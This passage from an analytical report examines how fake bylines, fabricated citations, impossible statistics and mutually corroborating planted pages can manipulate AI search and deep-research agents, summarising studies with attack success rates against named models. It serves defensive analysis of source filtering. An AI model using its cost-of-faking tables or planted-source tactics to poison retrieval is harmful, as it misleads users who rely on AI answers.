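where *T* is the threshold. If faking criterion *i* costs *cᵢ*, the manipulator wants the set of criteria that reaches *T* for the lowest total cost. Call this minimum cost *C*.

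Adding a criterion while keeping *T* the same can never raise *C*, because every set of criteria that reached the threshold before still reaches it. But it can lower *C* a lot. Suppose the threshold is 60. A good accuracy record is worth 40 points and costs 100 to fake, good sourcing is worth 20 and costs 30, and a byline and an "About" page are worth 10 each and cost 1 each. The cheapest way to pass is to fake everything except the sourcing, for 102. If the operator adds two more criteria worth 10 points and costing 1 each, the manipulator can fake everything except the accuracy record, which lowers *C* to 34.

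If a scheme's weights already add up to 100, the operator could instead shrink them to fit a new criterion, keeping the total at 100 and the threshold at 60. A new 10-point criterion that costs nothing to fake would still help the manipulator, who would then need only about 56 of the old points instead of 60. One that is expensive to fake could raise *C*, because anyone who skipped it would need about 67 of the old points.

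Making an existing criterion compulsory rules out every set that omits it, so *C* can't fall and is always at least the cost of faking that criterion. But an honest site that fails the criterion can no longer make up for it elsewhere. NewsGuard concedes that some highly professional sites don't name their journalists because naming them would put them in danger. These sites lose 5 points and can still score 95. If bylines were compulsory, a filter would exclude them, while a manipulator could still meet the requirement by inventing a name.

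The closest experimental test of this argument comes from phishing. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used a standard dataset of 11,055 phishing and legitimate sites, each described by 30 features. They gave each feature change a cost based on how long it takes, with 1 unit for a change a phisher could make within a day and 4 for one that takes several weeks. They then calculated which set of changes would make a detected phishing site pass as legitimate at the lowest total cost.

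All four types of classifier they trained were accurate on unaltered sites, but the median cost of evading each was only 2 units. Three cheap features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes. In the model they used for this test, doubling the cost of the cheap features doubled the median cost of evasion. Doubling the cost of slow features, such as domain age and traffic, made no difference because evaders rarely needed them.

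Allagan and colleagues tried a smaller set of eight features, most of them slow to change. The set still included the site's security certificate, which anyone can get free, and the median stayed at 2 because almost every evasion used the certificate. When the researchers also made it impossible to fully fake the slow features, 17–19% of phishing sites could no longer get past three of the four classifiers, but every site could still get past the fourth. Using only eight features also reduced accuracy on unaltered sites from 93–97% to 87–90%.

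The researchers assigned these costs themselves, and the dataset is old. Phishing campaigns are also much shorter than political propaganda campaigns. Allagan and colleagues cite a median phishing campaign length of under 21 hours, so a feature that takes weeks to build is useless to most phishers. The operators of a fake newspaper network can wait months, so domain age would probably deter them less.

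A better-designed classifier can sometimes help, because the floor on the cost applies only where one cheap change is enough to get past it. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) graded the cost to an attacker of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, with separate grades for increases and decreases. They then trained detectors of spam links on Twitter to resist the cheap changes. The best of 19 models made evasion 10.6 times as costly as ordinary training did. But training a model to resist larger changes usually made it less accurate and didn't always make it harder to evade. An operator could grade news criteria in the same way and give little weight to those that are cheap to fake.

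### The 60-point cut-off

Under NewsGuard's weights, a site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, can still reach the cut-off of 60 by passing the other seven. Making either of the two compulsory would exclude that site. The two failures normally occur together, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason for failing the second.

A site that lies outright would probably fail on corrections too, lowering its score to 47.5. A site that misleads by leaving things out has a better chance of passing the other seven criteria. It could print accurate headlines, label its opinion pieces, disclose its point of view and correct a minor error once a year, and still give readers a badly distorted picture.

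A site that reports accurately but never publishes corrections, mixes news with opinion, hides its owner and doesn't label advertising also gets 60. It loses 12.5 points for each of the first two faults and 7.5 for each of the last two. For most questions, an AI search system would do better to use this site than the misleading one, but raising the cut-off would exclude both.

This is why it matters that NewsGuard's chatbot excludes sources that promote provably false claims or are run by what NewsGuard calls hostile foreign adversaries, whatever their score. An operator that licensed the scores and applied only the 60-point cut-off would lose this protection. Even with these exclusions, the site that misleads by omission might get through if each sentence it prints is true.

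A single cut-off could also exclude a larger share of sources in one country than in another. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that US sources consistently score lower than those from other countries. They warn that splitting sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy can make research results invalid.

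### The content-injection barrier

Mochizuki and Noguchi studied which publishers AI search cites when people ask about political parties. They used their content-injection barrier to grade publishers by how hard it is to place content with each one.

They first checked whether each cited page was on the official site of the party in the question, which made it a primary source. For other pages, they gave two AI models the address and the domain's registration details and asked what kind of publisher it was. If the models disagreed, the researchers decided. The type of publisher then determined the barrier:

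| Group | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | The party in the question |
| Opponent | Rival parties |
| Low barrier | Platforms with user-written content, and self-owned sites such as personal blogs |
| Medium barrier | News media and other companies |
| High barrier | Universities and government bodies |

In May 2026 they asked three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 33 questions about each of 13 political parties, 5 in the United States and 8 in Japan. They asked each question once with each of three user profiles, which produced 3,861 answers. A typical question asked for a party's position on economic regulation.

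GPT-5 relied most on the parties themselves, with primary sources receiving 67.2% of its citations in the US and 83.1% in Japan. At most 0.1% went to low-barrier sources. Gemini cited low-barrier sources the most, at 12.9% in the US and 17.2% in Japan. Claude cited medium-barrier sources 59.3% of the time in the US and 37.1% in Japan, and primary sources 16.5% and 53.7% of the time. Gemini would therefore have been much more likely than GPT-5 to cite a false post on a blog or forum.

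Low-barrier pages also influenced the text less than you would expect from their number. In Japan they made up 17.2% of Gemini's citations but only 9.8% of its cited text. In most cases, the pages whose wording best matched the answer were more likely to be primary sources.

*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, analysed 4,200 answers and found that about 30% of citations were to low-barrier sources. Primary sources accounted for 25–45% in the US and 60–65% in Japan. The two studies used different questions and, for Gemini, a different model, so comparing them doesn't show that AI search has become safer.

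Mochizuki and Noguchi found a large gap between the party in power in the US and the others. The table gives the share of citations that went to the official site of the party in the question:

| System | Republican Party | Opposition parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |

The gap was smaller in Japan. The researchers conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation, but the US figures are weak evidence for this. They cover only one ruling party, and three of the four opposition parties were small ones that newspapers cover less. A party in power also publishes much of its policy on government sites, which count as high-barrier instead of primary. In GPT-5's answers about the Republicans, only 21.8% of citations went to medium-barrier sources and almost none to low-barrier ones. The party's own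 sources received 10.3%, so the remaining two-thirds or so must have gone to government, university or rival-party sites.

The search step seems to explain part of the difference between systems. Mochizuki and Noguchi ran the questions through Brave's search service and found that when its results contained few primary sources, the AI systems' answers tended to cite few too. They couldn't see the results the AI systems had received, so Brave's results are only an approximation of them.

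The three user profiles made almost no difference. They described a user with no political knowledge and neutral views, a knowledgeable progressive and a knowledgeable conservative. The profile's effect was about 0.02 in both countries on Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and it wasn't statistically significant. In the US, Gemini and Claude changed their citations slightly depending on whether the user's ideology matched the party's. A short description of a user may have less effect than months of real conversations, which the study didn't test.

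Mochizuki and Noguchi measured which publishers the systems cite, but didn't plant false content or test whether an attack would work. They acknowledge that their results cover only political questions in two countries, and that barriers vary within a category, for example between a peer-reviewed paper and a preprint or between one newspaper and another.

This last limitation is serious for anyone using the barrier as a filter. A manipulator can choose the easiest publisher in a category, so the lowest difficulty matters more than the average. The medium-barrier group includes newspapers with strict editors, newspapers that run unlabelled paid articles, and any company's website, where a seller can write whatever it likes about its own products. The low-barrier group is just as mixed, since it includes both a respected scientist's long-running blog and one that somebody registered yesterday.

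The sorting method may also put some sites in the wrong group. Mochizuki and Noguchi count fake newspapers such as Doppelganger's as low-barrier because their operators own the domains. But the researchers gave the models that sorted the publishers only each site's address and registration details, which the site's owner chooses or supplies. The models could also search the web, but they might find little about a new site. If a fake newspaper had a convincing name and listed a company as its owner, both models might classify it as news media, leaving the researchers no disagreement to resolve.

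## Authorship, credentials and declared professional standards

Much of what visitors can learn about a news site, such as its bylines, staff list, corrections policy and design, comes from its owner. Criteria based on this information are self-declared, meaning that the site supplies its own evidence. They are the easiest criteria for software to read and, with a few exceptions, the easiest to fake.

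### What raters look for and what software can read

Human raters look for bylines, published policies, labels on advertising and opinion, contact details and a masthead (the list of people who run the publication). Many people also judge a site by whether it looks professional.

Software can find most information about authorship, credentials and declared standards in a page's text or metadata. Many publishers use schema.org, a shared vocabulary of labels for search engines. It has fields for an article's author and for a news organisation's masthead, ethics policy, corrections policy and policy on when articles go without a byline.

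| Criterion | What software would read | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Named author with a biography | Byline, author field, linked profile page | Whether the person exists and wrote the article |
| Contact details | Addresses, phone numbers and forms | Whether anyone answers |
| Masthead | Staff page or masthead field | Whether those people work there |
| Labelled advertising | Words such as "sponsored", tags on paid links | Whether someone paid for the unlabelled articles |
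| News kept apart from opinion | Section names, article type | Whether the news pages are free of opinion |
| Ethics or corrections policy | Policy page or metadata field | Whether the newsroom follows it |
| Professional layout | Screenshot, density of advertising | Whether a newsroom exists behind the design |

A language model could also flag unlabelled articles that read like advertisements or opinion pieces. That would catch careless sites, but a seller who knows about the check can disguise an advertisement as a product test.

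The four questions about cost give similar answers for most of these criteria:

| Criterion | Who writes the evidence | Time needed | Reusable on many sites? | Loss if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and biography | The site | Minutes | Yes, but repeated names and photos connect the sites | The invented name, sometimes the site's standing |
| Contact details | The site | Minutes, plus time to reply | Yes | Little |
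| Masthead | The site | Minutes | Yes, with the same risk as biographies | As for authors |
| Advertising labels | The site | Minutes | Yes | Little, since secret payments are hard to prove |
| News and opinion labels | The site | A moment for each article | Yes | Little |
| Policies | The site | Minutes | Yes, word for word | Little |
| Layout | The site or a hired designer | Days | Yes | Little |

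A journalist at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a technology news site that used ChatGPT to rewrite other people's reporting without human help. A freelancer in Turkey built it in two days from a layout the journalist had picked, and the site published 53 articles in one day. An honest newspaper pays far more to meet the same criteria, because it has to employ the people on its masthead and deal with the complaints its corrections policy invites.

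Contact details are slightly better evidence than the rest, because a rater can write to the address and see who replies. Several of the suspect writers and experts described below never answered reporters' messages. But a language model can answer email, and some fakers reply readily.

### Invented journalists in real publications

In 2025 at least six publications turned out to have run articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who apparently didn't exist. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that most of the articles named and quoted people she couldn't trace. Wired's feature on couples who married inside games such as Minecraft quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who doesn't seem to exist. Mashable and Fast Company followed up that story, so the invention also reached outlets that had never dealt with the writer.

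Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, raised the alarm after Blanchard offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained. He couldn't find the town, which was also invented. Blanchard told him she had pieced the story together from public records requests and interviews, then ignored his request to see the records.

Wired had more chances than most to notice that a story was apparently AI-written. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the writer answered editing notes promptly, and Wired became suspicious only when she couldn't supply the details its payment system required. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably written by a person. Wired admitted that the article had not received a proper fact-check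 or a senior editor's review.

Blanchard used each published article to win over the next editor. One editor rejected her after she sent him two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He later said he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications. Getting the first article accepted is therefore the hard step, and a convincing record is easier to build after that.

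The Toronto magazine The Local asked for stories about health care privatisation and received a promising pitch from a freelancer named Victoria Goldiee. Futurism's *Slop for Slop* recounts that a quick Google search seemed to confirm that she had written for several publications. The Tyee (2026) reports that the editor found no trace of the Canadian bylines she claimed and began to investigate. Prior publication is only as reliable a criterion as the checks the other publications made, even though it appears to be a third-party one.

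Blanchard may have wanted only the fees, but other doubtful bylines appear on promotional articles. Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, raised questions about four finance writers with a history of writing favourably about new cryptocurrencies. Their work had appeared in Forbes, Entrepreneur and The Next Web, among others, and none of the publications that Waugh asked could verify their credentials. Two of the four featured in case studies on a public relations agency's website, and several had promoted coins linked to that agency. Three months earlier, Waugh's magazine had asked similar questions about four other writers, who had over 1,000 published articles between them.

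Such cases are evidence against the claim that news media have a medium barrier to content injection. A filter that rated whole sites would have let these articles through because the sites are well known, and the bylines would have made the articles more credible.

Getting quoted takes even less work than getting published. Forbes, Vice, Tom's Guide and other outlets quoted an art therapist, Dr Eleni Nicolaou, more than 30 times in a few months. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no evidence that she exists. Her photograph appears to be AI-generated, and her Facebook and LinkedIn profiles lead back to a shop that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Software that checked for matching profiles elsewhere would have found them and might have counted them as confirmation of her identity.

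Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026) reports that more than 50 unverifiable experts were found in UK outlets and had been cited over 1,000 times in total. Many reporters find experts through databases that connect the two. When Press Gazette compiled more than 100 affected articles, the newspaper group Reach removed those on its sites but said it was natural for journalists to trust such databases to a degree.

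### Invented and borrowed names on a publisher's own site

A manipulator who owns the site doesn't have to deceive an editor. Clickout Media, a marketing agency, took over VideoGamer, a British gaming site more than 20 years old. Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, found that the company had replaced staff with invented writers who had AI-generated photographs and biographies. Every article still carried a statement, presumably once true, that began "You can trust VideoGamer" and described a team of experts who spent hours testing games.

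Checking that an author exists wouldn't solve the problem. The journalist Ben Touati lost his job at another Clickout site in March 2026. In May he found new articles there under his name, which he believes AI had written. He complained under data-protection law, and the company replaced his name with someone else's. Then in July, 28 casino articles appeared under his byline (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*). A filter that looked him up would have found a real person with a career in technology and games journalism.

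Publishers caught using fake authors don't always lose much. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated a company that buys legitimate news sites and turns them into content farms. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, the company had published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with fabricated credentials. When the reporters asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept the sites running, publishing under "editorial team" bylines and the names of real people.

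### AI-written pages among the citations

Invented authors are more useful now that one person can fill a whole site with AI-written articles to publish under their names. To measure how much AI-written text AI search cites, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions on the environment, health and politics to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 distinct pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, which estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Pangram classified 3,056 pages, or about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

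Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8% of its cited pages, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These are shares of all cited pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall 16%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram first. It correctly classified all 200 texts by people and all 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI content. That error rate is correct only if AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm. If Pangram missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share of AI-generated pages would be about 23%. Pangram could also have wrongly flagged pages that people wrote. The texts by people all dated from before 2022, so the test couldn't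 show how Pangram treats a recent article that a person wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot.

The researchers also checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement disclosing AI use and found none, so a filter can't rely on publishers to declare it.

Excluding every page that a detector flags would also be unwise. The flagged pages included some from PubMed Central (a US government archive of medical papers), earth.gov and the Times of India, and the audit didn't assess whether the pages were accurate. Detection is a poor guide to a site as a whole. Of the 6,258 domains in the analysis, 28% had at least one flagged page, but two-thirds of those had only one.

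### What an authoritative appearance is worth

A manipulator who invents a source can choose how distinguished it sounds. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice affects deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

The researchers took 100 research tasks and devised a false conclusion for each. A language model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion, varying the authority of the institution named as the source (high, medium or low) and the style (academic paper, blog, news article or social media post). The researchers inserted these documents directly into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models, and published nothing on the web. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just mentioned or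 rebutted it.

None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. The comparisons of authority and style used three documents per task. The researchers kept the paper style while varying authority, and kept the institution's authority high while varying style.

| Condition | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
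| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source agents, style made a bigger difference than the institution, with a gap of 23.5 percentage points for style and 14.8 for the institution. For Gemini, the institution made the bigger difference, with a gap of 46 points against 26 for style. Gemini received the documents through its interface for users' own files, not through search, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the open-source agents.

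Gemini's caution about low-authority institutions would work against an honest crank, but a manipulator can invent a more authoritative name in seconds. When Zhu and colleagues were choosing a model to write the documents, one candidate invented the "Global Wealth Dynamics Institute" as a high-authority source and the "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" as a low-authority one. In their experiment, switching from a low-authority source name to a high-authority one raised Gemini's rate of false conclusions from 8% to 54%.

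The agents could probably have done better by checking their sources. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when asked to verify them. So models can often identify a false source when asked to check it, but still accept it when writing a report.

### AuthGR and the screenshot

Search companies have begun to score appearance deliberately. *From Relevance to Authority* (Lee, Back and colleagues, 2026) describes AuthGR, a system that researchers at Sungkyunkwan University and the Korean search company Naver developed to rank sites using their text and screenshots. A model that reads both gives each site an authority score from 0 to 100. It looks for expertise, official status and public interest, and for signs of commercial intent or harmful content. Its instructions give the screenshot priority over other evidence because promotional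 sites often imitate authoritative writing.

The researchers then trained a smaller language model to produce a short list of suitable sites for each query, rewarding it for choosing sites with high authority scores. The search engine adds a bonus to the ordinary relevance score of any page *d* on that list:

*S*(*d*) = *S*_rel(*d*) + 0.6 × (*N* − rank(*d*) + 1)/*N*,

where *N* is the length of the list. With ten sites on the list, the first gets a bonus of 0.6 and the last gets 0.06. Pages that aren't on the list keep their relevance score, so AuthGR promotes some sites without excluding any.

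In a blind comparison on 500 queries, people rated the results 3.41 out of 5 for relevance and authority, compared with 3.06 for the existing system. In a live test, clicks on documents rose by 22%. On 40,000 websites, the scoring model's judgement of whether a site showed expertise matched people's judgement 81% of the time using text alone, 92% using the screenshot alone and 97% using both.

That last figure may overstate how well the model performs. Lee and colleagues also report a Matthews correlation of 0.53 between the scores and human labels. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it corrects for one label being much more common than the other. If both figures describe the same set of sites, most probably had the same label, and a model that always gave that label would also have looked accurate.

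None of these tests measured whether the promoted pages were true, and none included a site designed to trick the scorer. Clicks and ratings show that people liked the results. The agreement with human labels shows that the model rates sites much as people do, so a design that fools people may well score highly too. When good design was expensive, it was evidence that someone had invested in the site and perhaps meant to keep it running, but it is much weaker evidence when a site costs $365.63.

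The score could even rank a propaganda site above a local newspaper. Lee and colleagues treat intrusive advertising as a sign of low quality, which makes sense for spam. But a struggling local newspaper may need a lot of advertising to survive, while a propaganda site with a political sponsor can do without it. AuthGR is probably better at demoting sites that exist to make money from clicks than those that exist to persuade.

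### Making a declaration costlier

A declaration is better evidence when someone else has checked it. Before a Journalism Trust Initiative audit, a publisher has to answer standard questions about its ownership and editorial procedures and publish the answers. The audit adds a real cost for each publisher, and a site with an invented newsroom would struggle to satisfy an auditor. Because anyone can copy a badge, software should check the certificate with the issuer.

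Audits have two weaknesses as a filter. They take a larger share of a small honest newspaper's income than of a well-funded campaign's. They also cover procedures, so a publisher could pass an audit and still choose its stories to mislead. A certificate would also have to lapse when a site changes owners, or a buyer like VideoGamer's could acquire the certificate with the domain.

The cases above suggest which checks on individual authors work. Searching for earlier bylines failed with Blanchard and Goldiee, and AI detection failed at Wired. Payment details exposed Blanchard because a payment system requires a legal identity, and Furedi's request for documents worked because only someone who had done the reporting could have met it. The Tyee's editor asked a freelancer under suspicion for a video call, and he agreed, so willingness to talk is weak evidence that a writer is genuine. An AI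 search operator can't run checks like these on millions of authors. It could ask publishers to confirm that they had run them, but that confirmation would be another declaration.

In a case like Touati's, the author also needs to confirm the byline. A journalist could keep a verified profile, outside the publisher's control, that lists the outlets they currently write for. A search system would then trust a byline only if both the publisher and the journalist confirmed it. This would stop a former employer from falsely using a journalist's name, provided that whoever runs the profiles verifies identities. Otherwise the shop behind Dr Nicolaou could set up a profile for her and confirm the byline itself.

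Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, requires very large online platforms to let media providers declare that they meet certain standards. Providers declare, among other things, that they disclose their ownership, are editorially independent of governments and political parties, and don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. They must also declare that they are subject to a media regulator or follow a recognised system of self-regulation, and give the contact details of the regulator or self-regulatory body. If a platform has reasonable doubt about that last point, it must ask that body for confirmation. If the platform accepts a provider's declaration, it must give the provider notice, and normally 24 hours to reply, before restricting the provider's content for breaking the platform's terms.

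Requiring the publisher to name a body that can contradict it is useful for a search filter. A false claim to be supervised by a regulator is easy to disprove, unlike a false claim to value accuracy. But the duty to ask covers only the claim about regulation. The declaration about AI is much weaker. Clickout told Waugh that it uses AI "in tandem with human checks and edits", and a company that says this could presumably make the declaration too.

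Regulation doesn't guarantee good checks either. Naked Politics, a small British outlet that published Blanchard, belonged to the press regulator Impress and said the article had gone through its usual editorial process. Membership made more difference afterwards, when the outlet consulted Impress, removed the article and explained publicly which standards it had failed to meet.

### Reasons to keep the criteria

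A criterion that is easy to fake can still be informative when a site fails it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of honest news sites and 80% of manipulators' sites name their authors. A byline then multiplies the odds that a site is honest by only about 1.2, but a missing byline multiplies the odds that it is a manipulator's by 4. This effect depends on some manipulators not bothering to add bylines. If they all did, the sites without bylines would mostly be honest ones, including those that withhold names to protect their reporters.

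The content farm that Harrison Dupré and Christian investigated had used invented names, but partly switched to "editorial team" because reporters checked them. This suggests that some manipulators will keep failing authorship criteria. Checking bylines more often makes it riskier to invent them and makes a missing byline more informative.

Names and contact details also give people something to check. Tobitt could investigate Blanchard because her articles named their interviewees, and Waugh could write to the suspect finance writers and ask their publishers about them. On a site with no authors, editors or address, a reader who finds an error has nobody to ask. These details help people even if software can't tell a true declaration from a false one.

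A false declaration is also unusually strong evidence against a site once somebody exposes it. An inaccurate article may be an honest mistake, but inventing a writer with a photograph and a career is deliberate. An operator could therefore give a site little or no credit for having bylines and policies, but impose a heavy, lasting penalty for fabricating them. The penalty should fall on publishers responsible for the fabrication, not on those deceived by an outsider.

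## Sourcing, evidence and agreement between pages

Sourcing is the evidence an article gives for its claims, whereas bylines and policies are evidence about its publisher. A reader can follow the sourcing without knowing who wrote the article. NewsGuard and MBFC both consider sourcing in their ratings. A manipulator can fake it too, and how much work that takes depends on how much the rater checks.

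### Three meanings of good sourcing

A rater who calls a page well sourced may mean only that it cites something. Software can check this by counting links and references, but a language model can add a dozen to a false article in seconds.

A stricter rater checks that the cited source exists and supports the claim. When NPR tested chatbots on propaganda, one question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. A search of Le Point's own site would have exposed the fake. AI search has the same problem with its own citations. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's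 AI Overviews.

The strictest test is corroboration, which means that several sources reached the claim independently. Suppose a source would report an event 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. One report then multiplies the odds that the event happened by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three sources that report it independently multiply the odds by 4³, or 64. If two of them copied the third, the odds rise only fourfold, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the original report was true.

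Faking a citation takes almost no effort. Faking a source that supports the claim takes a little more, because the manipulator has to write that source as well. Corroboration should be the hardest to fake, but only if someone checks whether the agreeing pages are connected. Each page then needs its own owner, host, text and history, so the manipulator can't reuse the same work across many sites. If a filter just counts the pages that agree, a manipulator who has written one page can generate more with almost no extra effort.

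### Citations that nobody checks

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how a citation affects a model's judgement of a claim. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The researchers used a two-by-two design that combined true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. They also presented each claim without a citation for comparison.

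Each citation gave only an author, a journal or other venue, and a year, so the models had no text to read. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A citation therefore counted as "real" if the publication existed, whether or not it supported the claim.

Seven models responded to the claims, and another model, which had the correct answers, marked each response right or wrong. Averaged over true and false claims, both real and fabricated citations increased errors in every model. On true claims, fabricated citations raised the error rate by 3 (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22 (Llama 3.1 8B) percentage points. Real citations raised it in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points in GPT-5.4 mini.

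Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to pressure from authority. This is odd, because a model that deferred to the citation would accept the true claim and make fewer errors. In Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations also reduced errors on false claims, by 7 to 14 points. The citations seem to have made these three models more likely to reject any claim, true or not. In Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models, errors rose on both true and false claims, which neither a tendency to accept cited claims nor a tendency to reject them explains well.

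The researchers also say that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation, but their own figures contradict this for two of the seven models. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, got 24% of these claims wrong, compared with 42% of false claims that had no citation.

Khurana and colleagues sorted venues into four tiers and found that prestige made almost no difference to error rates, which varied by less than 4 points between tiers in every model, with no consistent trend. The way a prompt presented the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source's name was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models.

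AuthorityBench changed one name in a bare reference, whereas Zhu and colleagues supplied whole documents attributed to an institution. This difference may explain why their results on prestige seem to conflict. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a more authoritative institution made Gemini much more likely to adopt a false conclusion. A manipulator would probably gain more from inventing a prestigious publisher than from inventing references to prestigious sources.

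For a search filter, these results are a reason to give a page no credit for citations until something has checked them.

### Impossible statistics

Statistics also make a page look well supported. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers varied whether one source's message contained a bare claim, a sensible method without statistics, a sensible method with valid or impossible statistics, or technical jargon that didn't fit the task.

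In the customer example, the impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share of about 75%, the width should be roughly

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, which is nearly 60 times as wide.

Pradhan and Goley measured the source's influence as

(*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*),

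where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the source's figure and *c* is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. In one case an analyst put the share at 49% while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, then settled on an estimate of 52–55%. That is a score of between 0.82 and 0.91.

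When the source disagreed with all the others, describing a sensible method gave it a lot of influence on the models, and adding valid statistics gave it more. Adding impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Inappropriate jargon had little effect, so the models weren't simply responding to technical language.

The models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the source's message alone. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but they were less reliable on the other two topics. Five models usually caught an implausibly high correlation in a public health example, while GPT-5.4 caught it only 20% of the time. No model caught a subtler error in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid message, so the researchers counted a success only when a model named the specific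 flaw.

In the group chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval only 12–29% of the time. Even when they did, they endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of cases. Pradhan and Goley found a related pattern in the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. Simple classifiers trained on that activity could usually tell valid numbers from impossible ones when the message stood alone, but did little better than chance when four sources were present.

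Telling the models to think critically about all sources changed little. Telling them to verify the statistics lowered Sonnet's influence score by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. A checklist that named the exact flaws lowered it by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this reduced reliance on both kinds "blanket skepticism", but the term is too strong for some of their results. For example, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. However, an operator wouldn't know in advance which flaws to list, and the same checklist made Qwen rely more on the impossible statistics.

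It might work better to check each page's figures separately, before the model compares the pages. The operator would need a way to handle false alarms, because the models readily criticised valid statistics. The experiment also used short chat messages, so its exact figures may not carry over to web pages.

### Planted pages that agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, studied what happens when several planted pages support each other. In their test, SearchGEO, they gave 13 models 44 tasks on health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each task, a manipulator wanted the answer to recommend a particular brand. The models searched a stored copy of real Google results, in which the researchers had replaced the top result or the top three with their own pages, which they did not publish on the web.

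SearchGEO assumes that the planted pages have already met the retrieval condition. Its attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the model recommended the brand, so it doesn't estimate how often such an attack would work on the live web.

The forged-institution condition used one page from an official-looking body. The apparent-agreement condition used three planted pages that didn't mention one another, one resembling an institution's site, one a news site and one a forum. The combined condition used an institutional page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. Hiding text in a page or making its search snippet misleading rarely worked.

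| Model | All conditions | Forged institution | Apparent agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
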